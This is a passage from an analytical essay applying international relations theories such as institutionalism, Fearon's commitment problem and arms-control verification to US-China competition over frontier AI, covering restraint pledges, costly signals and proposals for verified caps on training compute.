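Ruggie (1995), another critic of Mearsheimer, notes that American policymakers after the Second World War had institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and pursued them against realist opposition. This suggests that they wanted more than to manage the balance of power, but it does not show that they followed the rules when doing so hurt American interests. The post-war order also mostly reassured America's allies, who faced a common threat from the Soviet Union outside it, so it is a better precedent for binding the United States to Britain or Japan than to China.

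The payoff table leaves out taboos, which can make leaders rule out an option without weighing its advantages and disadvantages. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, because the country also held back against enemies that had none, such as North Vietnam and Iraq. She argues that, over the decades, officials came to regard nuclear use as something a civilised country does not do.

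Realists can answer that leaders also had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons, such as the lack of good targets and the danger of setting a precedent. The taboo also forbids only the use of nuclear weapons, and nuclear states have kept their arsenals. A similar norm might one day prevent governments from letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, since that is a single dramatic act that most leaders already dislike. A taboo on military AI in general would be much harder to build. Trump's June memorandum directs the security services to make the most advanced models widely available, and people are unlikely to come to see using AI as unthinkable if thousands of officials do it every day.

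### Do states keep only easy promises?

States keep most of the treaties they sign. Some legal scholars and political scientists, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that breaches usually come from vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that help and persuasion work better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) object in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that a good compliance record may show only that states choose undemanding treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses 75 percent less but makes no more mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

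They measure a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and value next year's gains at 95 percent of this year's. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent will hold if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

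Cold War arms control fits this rather well. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was building none. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers but still allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Later treaties made larger cuts, with START reducing warheads by 40 percent. But Downs and colleagues hesitate to credit these cuts to unenforced cooperation, because the Soviet political system was disappearing and nobody can say what the Soviet Union would otherwise have built.

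In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) makes a related argument about Article VIII, an International Monetary Fund rule under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. The paper asks whether states comply because they signed or because of the conditions that led them to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reply in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can attract states that were already likely to comply and still make them comply more than they otherwise would have, so evidence of selection does not rule out an effect. They also dispute von Stein's statistical method. Their point about selection is logically sound, but a rule about currency payments is very different from a limit on weapons, where a state may not survive being cheated.

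The oil tanker case is more useful because both camps cite it. For decades, tankers discharged oil at sea at several times the legal limit, and governments could do little about it. In 1978, governments began requiring tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, which were expensive and reduced cargo space. Compliance became almost perfect. Keohane and Martin take this as evidence that treaty rules changed behaviour, and it is hard to call the rule shallow when owners had strong reasons not to comply. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both points are right. The new rule worked because it applied to equipment that inspectors could check in port, and because governments could easily impose a penalty that was expensive for the owner.

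Measuring a treaty's depth on the day of signing can also understate it. A promise that is easy to keep today may be very hard to keep in ten years, when technology or the balance of power has changed. If the state still keeps it, the treaty was deeper than it looked. Downs and colleagues don't object to shallow treaties, and they accept that deep cooperation needs little enforcement if states' incentives change. They warn against inferring that states will keep hard agreements because they keep easy ones. For example, a government that reliably reports AI accidents has not shown that it would stop a training run it expected to put it ahead of its rivals.

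### What institutionalists should expect for AI

Applied to frontier AI, the argument leads to different expectations for different agreements.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Can the other side see it? | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning each other about AI accidents | Small | Sometimes | Early agreement, usually kept |
| A common test for dangerous models | Small once both use it | Yes, if both disclose results | A dispute over whose test, then steady use |
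| A cap on the size of training runs | Large if more training could bring a lasting lead | Partly, through chips and data centres | Agreement only with inspection and a ready penalty |
| A ban on military use of general-purpose models | Large | Hardly | No agreement, or one that states break |

Institutionalists therefore expect narrow agreements and exchanges of information to come first, such as the AI-incident channel that Washington announced after talks with Beijing in September 2026. But realists also expect states to make promises that demand little of them, so such agreements do little to show which theory is right. Keohane and Martin suggest looking for periods in which the underlying conditions changed quickly while the institution stayed the same. For AI, a good test would be whether a state keeps an agreed limit after it has pulled ahead and could gain by leaving. It would count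 against the institutionalists if governments refused or broke a limit that was easy to monitor and left little to gain by cheating.

### The precedents of radio and the internet

In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, is pessimistic about even modest controls. She classes AGI as an information technology. It has no physical military effect until someone connects it to a weapon or to infrastructure such as a pipeline. States have accepted binding treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they regulate aviation and spaceflight. For the internet, they have produced reports by groups of UN experts, confidence-building measures and non-binding limits. They have agreed on no controls for industrial and military automation. Dumbacher argues that arms control has usually relied on tests, quantities or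 uses that other states can observe, and that leaders feel less urgency about intangible harms.

The pattern is real, but it seems to depend less on whether a technology is kinetic than on whether states can see cheating and what they gain by it. Dumbacher's list of kinetic technologies includes autonomous weapons, which have only a political declaration, and biological weapons, whose treaty has limited means of enforcement. Radio, which is non-kinetic, has an international body, the International Telecommunication Union, that helps states coordinate their use of frequencies. Institutionalists can easily explain that success. Two countries that broadcast on the same frequency drown each other out, so both gain from a common plan, and neither can break it without the other noticing. In cyberspace, an intruder gains by breaking the rules and can often hide, so institutionalists expect agreements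 there to be weak.

The implications for AI are mixed. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel meant to avoid this problem by rewarding companies that make military systems recognisable. Member firms could charge governments more and would keep access to lucrative markets that might exclude other firms. The tanker rule was similarly enforced largely through the threat of losing business.

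However, unlike the internet, frontier training still depends on large numbers of chips that officials can license and count. Inspectors could use those chips to check a limit on big training runs, much as they could check the oil rule by looking at a ship's ballast tanks. A limit on the use of finished models would be much harder to check, since a government can run a copied model on ordinary-looking servers without outsiders knowing what it is doing. Dumbacher's comparison with the internet therefore fits military and intelligence uses of AI better than it fits the building of the largest models. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models on far fewer chips, the comparison will fit both well.

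## Why promises made before a shift in power are hard to believe

A state cannot make a believable promise that it will later have reason to break. This is known as the commitment problem. An inspector who counts chips can report whether a rival is keeping an agreement today, but not what the rival will do once it is much stronger. A government that expects to gain a large lead in AI may sincerely offer restraint now and still find that nobody will rely on the offer.

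Fearon (1995) gives the standard account in *Rationalist explanations for war*. War is costly, so there should be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting, yet rational governments sometimes fight. One reason is that they bluff about their strength and resolve. Another is the commitment problem, which can cause a war between two states that have no secrets from each other and would both rather avoid it.

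### A bargain that the stronger state would break

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each of three periods. In each period, the rising state proposes a split, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war gets everything in the remaining periods, but fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.2. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning now, but only 10 percent from the second period on.

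War now is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.2, or 1.3, to the declining state. War in the second period would be worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.2, or 0, so the rising state could then offer nothing and still expect peace. Even if the rising state gives up everything in the first period, peace is worth only 1 to the declining state. The declining state therefore attacks, because 1 is less than 1.3.

Both states could have done better than war, which is worth 1.3 to each. A binding promise to give the declining state 0.45 a period would be worth 1.35 to it and 1.65 to the rising state. But in the second period the rising state could take all of the remaining 2 instead of the agreed 1.1. Both states can foresee this, so the promise is worthless even if the rising state makes it sincerely.

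The outcome depends on how far and how fast the declining state's chances fall.

| Declining state's chance of winning in each period | War now | Best peace it can expect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 10%, 10% | 1.3 | 1.0 | War |
| 50%, 40%, 40% | 1.3 | 1.6 | Peace |
| 50%, 30%, 10% | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |

When the declining state's chance falls only to 40 percent, it could still get 0.6 by fighting in the second period, so the rising state has to keep offering it at least that much. In the last row, the declining state ends up as weak as in the first, but in two steps, and the rising state has to give it 0.4 along the way. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) also finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining fail in several kinds of conflict. An AI lead that builds up over ten years should therefore be less dangerous than an equal lead that arrives in one.

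The example gives the rising state all the bargaining power. Powell's condition for war is stricter, requiring the shift in power over one period to exceed what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the first row, the rising state could get 1.3 by fighting now and 1.6 by fighting later, and this gain of 0.3 is less than the 0.4 that war would waste. A declining state that bargained hard enough could therefore secure 0.4 after the shift, which would make peace worth 1.4 and war unnecessary. A decisive strategic advantage would rule this out, because a state that is certain to win at no cost has no reason to leave its rival 0.4.

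A longer future makes matters worse here, although it helped in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the two states divide ten periods instead of three, fighting immediately is worth 4.8 to the declining state. With a fall to 40 percent, peace is worth at most 4.4, so it fights, although the same fall did not lead to war with three periods. The cost of war is unchanged, but the state has more periods of weakness to fear.

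Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will later have to accept, not a later attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power, which would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have been glad to promise not to do this, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He thinks this fear probably made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

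In the model, the rising state can also avoid war by giving away some of its future strength. In the first row of the table, suppose it transfers enough to keep its rival's later chance of winning at 25 percent instead of 10. Peace is then worth as much as war to the declining state, and the rising state gets 1.7 instead of 1.3. European powers sometimes did something similar by letting others make compensating gains after one of them had won territory. With AI, the leader might share chips or model weights. A selfish state therefore has a reason to hand over power, which realists tend to regard as a mistake, but only if it believes its rival would otherwise attack.

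### A pledge not to trample

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examine how the United States could make a believable promise of this kind about AI. The United States would pledge not to use a decisive advantage in AI to threaten a rival's survival, which they call "trampling". It could still build the most powerful AI and gain that advantage, so restraint here is narrower than a decision not to build or use a capability. They don't claim that this is the best policy, and they leave aside the alternatives of preserving a balance in AI or not building superintelligence at all.

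The pledge is meant to serve American self-interest, because a rival that expected to be trampled might start a war to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear escalation. The United States sometimes accepted a similar trade-off in the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

Such a pledge would solve only part of Fearon's problem. Russia could harm Austria-Hungary without conquering it, and the United States could keep a promise not to threaten China's survival while using its lead to dictate terms on trade or Taiwan. But a pledge should still start with survival, since few lesser stakes would justify attacking a nuclear power.

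Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to making such promises credible. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Assurances can also fail without such a shift. Russia invaded Ukraine despite having promised to respect its borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil. The type-shift problem is that the government's aims may change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. Trump replaced Biden's rules on AI in national security without having gained a decisive advantage.

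### Which costs make a promise believable

A costly signal shows a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by sending it. Patell and Guest consider four kinds, which differ in when the state bears the loss and whether it avoids the loss by keeping its promise.

| Signal | When the state pays | What happens if it keeps its promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public vow that would damage the government's reputation if it broke it |
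| Sunk cost | Now | It has still paid | Money spent on making models obey published rules |
| Instalment cost | Later | It still pays | A commitment to keep funding that work |
| Reducible cost | Now | It gets the payment back | Assets that a third party holds as a deposit |

Sunk and instalment costs fail to show that a government is restrained, because an aggressive government would accept even higher costs to avoid a preventive war. Suppose that trampling others after the shift in power is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would cost either of them 20. A restrained government would accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive government would accept up to 120, because it also wants to survive long enough to collect the 100. Any cost that deters the aggressive government is therefore too high for the restrained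 one.

The other two signals can work because they change what the government will want to do later. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100, even an aggressive government keeps it, and the rival no longer needs to know which kind of government it faces. The formal appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* gives this condition as *V*<sub>D</sub> ≤ *m*, where *V*<sub>D</sub> is the value of exploiting the advantage and *m* is the penalty. In the model, a penalty of 60 has no effect on an aggressive government, but real governments differ in how much they want dominance, and 60 might stop some of them.

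Damage to a state's reputation is unlikely to be a penalty that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gains by it, and foreign governments would have little power to punish a state with a decisive advantage. A deposit that the state loses if it breaks its promise doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval, but it has to be as large as the penalty required.

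Patell and Guest also model a restrained government that might turn aggressive. The rival holds back only if *p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is the chance of such a turn, *c* is what the rival would lose in a war and *V*<sub>B</sub> is what it would lose if the other state trampled it. If the rival would lose 20 in a war and 100 if trampled, it can tolerate a chance of up to 20 percent. If each American election has a 10 percent chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the risk is 19 percent after two elections and passes that limit after three, when it reaches 27 percent.

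The appendix applies this condition when the penalty already deters an aggressive government. That seems to be a mistake, because a government that turned aggressive would still keep the promise to avoid the penalty. The condition matters when the penalty is too small, or when the new government wants dominance more than expected. A large enough penalty therefore helps with both problems, and a rival has to worry about American elections mainly when the penalty is small.

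### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest propose several measures that need no technical breakthrough. Diplomacy is the easiest, but an aggressive government can give private assurances as readily as a restrained one. Regular talks could still help when governments change, because they would give rivals fresh evidence about the new officials. They would also help Washington find out whether anyone believed its promises.

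Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. This would constrain the US government only if the models refused its orders to violate that sovereignty and the rule was hard for officials to remove. Current training methods can't guarantee that models would refuse. The rule would also be hard to reconcile with the ban on company vetoes in Trump's June memorandum.

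The government could also restrict access to models that lack this rule, audit their use and publish any change to the specification. These procedures would have to slow down an official who wanted to misuse a model, or at least expose the misuse. Appointing military and political leaders with a record of respecting sovereignty would help only if rivals knew about that record and expected those leaders to stay in office and keep their views.

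Patell and Guest make more specific proposals about Congress. The Pentagon protects its most secret weapons through Special Access Programs, and it tells only a handful of legislators about some of them. Patell and Guest suggest ending that practice for weapons derived from AI. They also suggest that Congress insist on consultation before a first strike, which they define as an attack meant to prevent or severely limit retaliation, and that it tighten the rules that let presidents delay reporting covert action.

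These reforms would have to be worded to cover AI weapons. A bill introduced in 2014 required consultation for combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Rivals would also have to expect Congress to object and the president to care about its objections. Some of these reforms could backfire, because a sudden interest in rules for AI weapons might suggest that the United States was about to acquire such weapons.

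Patell and Guest hope that several such measures together might reassure a rival even if no single one would. That is plausible if the rival is only moderately worried. But many of these measures depend on the same American institutions and could fail for the same reason, so together they offer less reassurance than independent measures would. For example, a rival that expects a president to ignore Congress has little reason to trust the procedures inside the executive branch.

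### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee would make trampling difficult or impossible, whatever the government later wanted. Developers could build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, such as designing new superweapons, or systems that have those capabilities but reliably refuse to use them for trampling.

Either guarantee would have to cover much more than one model. Rivals would need to know that the United States had no secret models without the guarantee, and that nobody had altered the ones it disclosed. A safe model could also help invent a weapon that worked without AI, or build a successor without its limits. Passing the guarantee from each generation of models to the next might prevent such a successor, but it could make mistakes or malicious rules permanent. Special chips could enforce limits on what models can do, although their designers think the technology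 may take several years to develop.

Patell and Guest then consider more speculative mechanisms, starting with escrow, in which a third party would hold American assets that the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. Chips would be a better asset than money, because AI might make a sum that is large today seem small. The United States could keep the chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so it would never need to ask for them back. The host would have to be able to destroy them before American forces could seize them, and losing them would have to harm the United States more than dominance would benefit it.

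Active shields are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, since a rival gains little if the United States locks some missiles and leaves others unlocked. They would also have to resist deception by both sides, because an American government might fake an attack to unlock them and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. It would be simpler to make a weapon that doesn't work inside a rival's territory, because the weapon would only have to determine its own location.

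The last mechanism, automatic degradation, would damage important American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres, if the United States struck first. The closest precedent is the 2015 UN resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, under which sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A trigger for AI would have to detect a real first strike but ignore a faked one, or an enemy could use it to disarm the United States without attacking. It would also have to cover any new systems that Washington built to escape it.

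Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today. The measures that would make restraint most believable come close to relinquishing control, because they give a foreign host or a machine some of the final say over American power. A government would find these measures attractive only if it greatly feared a preventive war.

### How sure a rival would have to be

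Patell and Guest conclude that credibility is hard to achieve when a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, and easier when the rival has realistic doubts. Under their threshold, with the earlier numbers, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that an American government with a decisive advantage would trample it. If modest reforms cut the rival's estimate from 50 percent to 30 percent, it would still attack.

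If the advantage is certain, the reforms fail because they leave the risk at 30 percent, which is still above the threshold. Suppose instead that the rival sees an 80 percent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, an 80 percent chance that the United States will get it. The same reforms then cut the overall risk from 32 percent to 19 percent, which is below the threshold, and prevent a war. The conclusion therefore holds even if the rival has only modest doubts about the advantage.

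The comparison also assumes that an attack would work. If an attack had only a 50 percent chance of stopping the American programme, the rival would have reason to attack only if it put the risk above 40 percent. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Countries can also reduce what they stand to lose. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States build up its resilience and its defences against AI-enabled attack. A rival that halved its potential loss in the same way could tolerate twice the risk.

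However, a breakthrough might quickly end the rival's doubts and convince it that the advantage was real and that the United States almost had it. Reforms that had been sufficient the day before would then no longer be enough, and Washington might not learn that its promises had failed until the rival acted. This is a reason to start on the slower measures early, while they still look unnecessary.

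### Is a decisive advantage possible?

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI is artificial superintelligence, and that American assurances of peaceful intent would not reassure Russia. They would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of promises. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, where Khoja also works and which funds the publication where the essay appeared.

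Hendrycks and Khoja's case depends on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected that a decisive lead was doubtful because the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state which automated its research first could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about this.

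That is a good reason for a rival to be afraid, but it doesn't show that assurances are useless. Patell and Guest point out that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could deliberately build trust. A promise only has to reduce the fear below the point at which war looks better. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most projections put months to years between the start of recursion and superintelligence. A shift that takes years leaves more room for a bargain than one that takes weeks.

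A large lead in AI research also does not immediately give a state a decisive advantage. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a brilliant design for drone swarms would still need factories, production lines and an army that had learned to use them. He adds that even a perfect missile defence would not stop a rival from smuggling a nuclear bomb into a port. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, he notes, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Patell and Guest cite similar doubts from Coates and from Winter-Levy and Lalwani, and they accept that an attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level.

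Fearon's argument is strongest against the claim that a lead in AI would let one great power conquer another. It is weaker if AI could control the minds of a rival's leaders, and he admits he has no answer to that possibility. It also gives little reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons, although they could not realistically fight a preventive war against the United States.

Nuclear weapons also affect whether a preventive war makes sense. In one version of Powell's model, war destroys a share *d* of everything at stake. Even for very patient states, a preventive war is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning would otherwise shift by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys a fifth, the chance must shift by more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. But this assumes that the stronger state would also suffer in a later war. If AI let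 that state win unharmed, the weaker state would lose its bargaining power, and even a ruinous war might seem better than submission. So as long as the threat of nuclear retaliation remains credible, it keeps a decisive advantage out of reach and makes a preventive war hard to justify.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to prevent a rival's. Fearon's model can explain this, because a leader that expects others to catch up is a declining state and may fear the peace it will have to accept when its monopoly ends. A pledge to let rivals survive would therefore have to include letting them build powerful AI of their own, or at least not bombing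 their data centres when they come close.

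## Checking that a rival has stopped without exposing one's own secrets

An agreement to stop training larger models is safer to sign if each side would soon notice a breach by the other. In the repeated game between A and B, a state that raced got one good year before its rival retaliated. If it can race unseen for *k* years, it gets *k* good years, and holding back is at least as good only if

*w*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

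With the original payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The weight *w* that a government must place on next year's payoff is 0.5 if cheating stays hidden for one year, about 0.71 for two years and about 0.84 for four. If the temptation payoff is 50 instead of 5, the required weight is 0.96 for one hidden year and 0.99 for four.

Detection doesn't have to be certain, though. Suppose the rival has the same chance of noticing cheating each year. A government that gives next year's payoff 0.9 times the weight of this year's does at least as well by complying if that chance is at least 11 percent. If racing while the rival complies brings a payoff of 10 a year, the chance has to be at least 39 percent.

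### Why states refuse inspectors

A state can make cheating easier to detect by letting inspectors in, so fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why states sign so few arms control agreements. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections that show whether a state is arming often also show where it is weak. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or start arming than keep the deal.

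If the inspecting state values each year's payoff at 0.9 times the previous year's, an agreement that brings 3 a year is worth 30 to it. Say that turning on its rival would be worth 22 without inspections, and that each percentage point in the chance of detection adds 0.4, because inspectors who can spot more cheating also find more targets. Above a 20 percent chance of detection, turning on its rival is worth more than 30, so the inspecting state would break the deal. If the inspected state would get 5 from racing alone, any chance of detection between 11 and 20 percent works for both sides. If it would get 10, the inspectors need a 39 percent chance, far more than the inspected state can safely allow, so the two states cannot make a deal even though both would be better off with one.

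Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except arming, however tempting the weapon. A cheater caught at once gains no more than it could have gained by arming openly without a deal. A deal is harder to sustain in the repeated game because a cheater always gets a year's head start. An AI agreement would be closer to the repeated game if governments needed months to respond to a breach they had already seen.

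Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The inspectors needed to enter palaces where he lived and question an office that handled both weapons secrets and his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his domestic opponents. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman believe the 2003 war would not have happened if inspectors could have verified Iraq's disarmament without endangering Saddam, but that assumes Washington would have left him in power once it knew he had disarmed.

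Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want other countries to know. The great powers did limit battleships, which took years to build in the open and which spies could count without inspectors. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented.

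Washington and Moscow found a way to verify limits on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to evade satellites, while protecting other secrets. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed giving inspectors access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

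### When civilian and military uses look alike

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, they will see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

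| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for a deal | Warships: deals that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: the "dead zone", where deals almost always fail |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States accept this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. A ban on anti-satellite weapons is harder to verify, because even a net for clearing debris from orbit resembles a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures needed to attempt verification might create an unacceptable risk.

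The pattern is fairly strong, but Vaynman and Volpe themselves classified the technologies, and they don't claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate. They place AI in the dead zone too, and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges".

That forecast is more convincing for a ban on military AI than for a cap on all large training runs, because inspectors enforcing a cap don't have to tell military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to separate military ones from civilian ones. That might have harmed the civilian economy too much. A cap on training would also sacrifice civilian benefits, though people could keep using existing models. The cap would not solve the secrecy problem, because inspectors would still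 enter data centres that do other sensitive work.

### A verified limit on training, step by step

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes how such a cap might work, based on an earlier proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues. The design has six parts, and a rival would learn something from each.

1. Governments agree on a compute threshold, the largest amount of calculation that anyone may use to train a model. The number itself reveals little, but a government that argues hard for a particular figure may show what it plans to build.
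2. Each government registers its AI chips and moves every cluster above a certain size into declared data centres. A rival learns how much computing power the country has and where to find it, which would help in planning an attack.
3. Monitoring equipment in the data centres checks that nobody is using the chips for prohibited training. Over months, its records could reveal how often a company runs experiments, how reliable its machines are and how quickly the state could switch them to other work.
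4. Inspectors track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. They would learn how many chips a country can make and perhaps where its production is weak.
5. Governments restrict research that would let developers build dangerous models below the threshold. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers, from which a rival could learn who the best ones are and what they know.
6. Foreign inspectors check that the other five measures are working. This is the most revealing part, because each state must also show that its military sites don't contain large numbers of undeclared chips.

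The cap applies to training because, as Barnett writes, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Under his plan, people could keep using existing models, which he doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous. If someone did train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters. They couldn't rely on deleting the model instead, because nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

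The cap would not last long without the restrictions on research. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If governments set the cap at a hundredth of what a dangerous model requires today, developers could legally build one after about four years at the slow rate, or just over a year at the fast rate. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to inspect ever smaller clusters and learn ever more about each other's industry.

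Some measures would reduce what a rival learns. States can use satellite images, electricity use and sales records to check, without entering a building, whether large numbers of chips have gone missing. A neutral body could inspect and report only whether each state was complying, although the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust it. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm it. That would reveal much less about what the machines had been doing, but the owners would lose all use of them.

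### How much checking is enough

In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each government had made a political judgment about how much doubt it could accept. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

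Daley fears that AI would turn this kind of disagreement into a vicious circle. A government worried about espionage restricts what inspectors can see. Opponents in the other country can then use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard, which requires more access and increases the fear of espionage. Better AI may help inspectors catch cheating, but it also helps them infer secrets from harmless-looking records, including ones they collected years before.

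The missile sensor is a good precedent for checking without exposing secrets, since it gave inspectors the information they needed and little else. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same property, which he calls "filterability". The inspected state should be able to verify what the other side collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system would withstand a hostile government. Scientists spent two decades testing methods later used in the verification system for a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and AI negotiators probably wouldn't have that long.

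Inspectors would also have to detect a prohibited training run before the developer finished and copied the model, because after that it would be too late for a rival to stop it. For a very powerful model, a delay of a few months in detection could therefore matter more than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that the rival can still punish the cheater afterwards.

Daley analyses a more modest bargain, in which both countries declare and monitor large training runs but neither has to stop. Each would get a warning and not need to mobilise in panic over a rumour. The bargain suits two governments that expect any lead to be temporary, but a government that expected a permanent lead would have no reason to warn the other.

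### Would China cheat while the United States complied?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China ignored it. China would also benefit from slowing everyone down because it is behind in the most capable models and the chips to run them. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which its neighbours knew about and did not punish, and Soviet violations during the Cold War.

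They also call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime". The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment. They propose that Washington deny China and its allies advanced chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access instead of signing a treaty. They disclose in a footnote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article containing this technical argument.

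Supporters of verification can reply that inspections exist because states expect each other to cheat. The Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons under a treaty that had no inspectors. The example of the legal brief and the phishing campaign shows that inspectors can't easily police how people use a finished model, but they wouldn't need to do that to enforce a cap on training.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy requires much of the same monitoring. Washington can't deny China chips unless it knows where they are, and the article describes how smuggling and rented computing power get around today's controls. An embargo that China partly evades still slows it down, but a treaty that one side evades could hold back only the other. A treaty therefore requires better monitoring than an embargo does.

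The embargo also has a time limit. Dodge and Hochberg estimate that the West's control over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. If the embargo pushes China to build its own complete chip industry, a later agreement would have to cover more factories, and China would have more reason to hide them.

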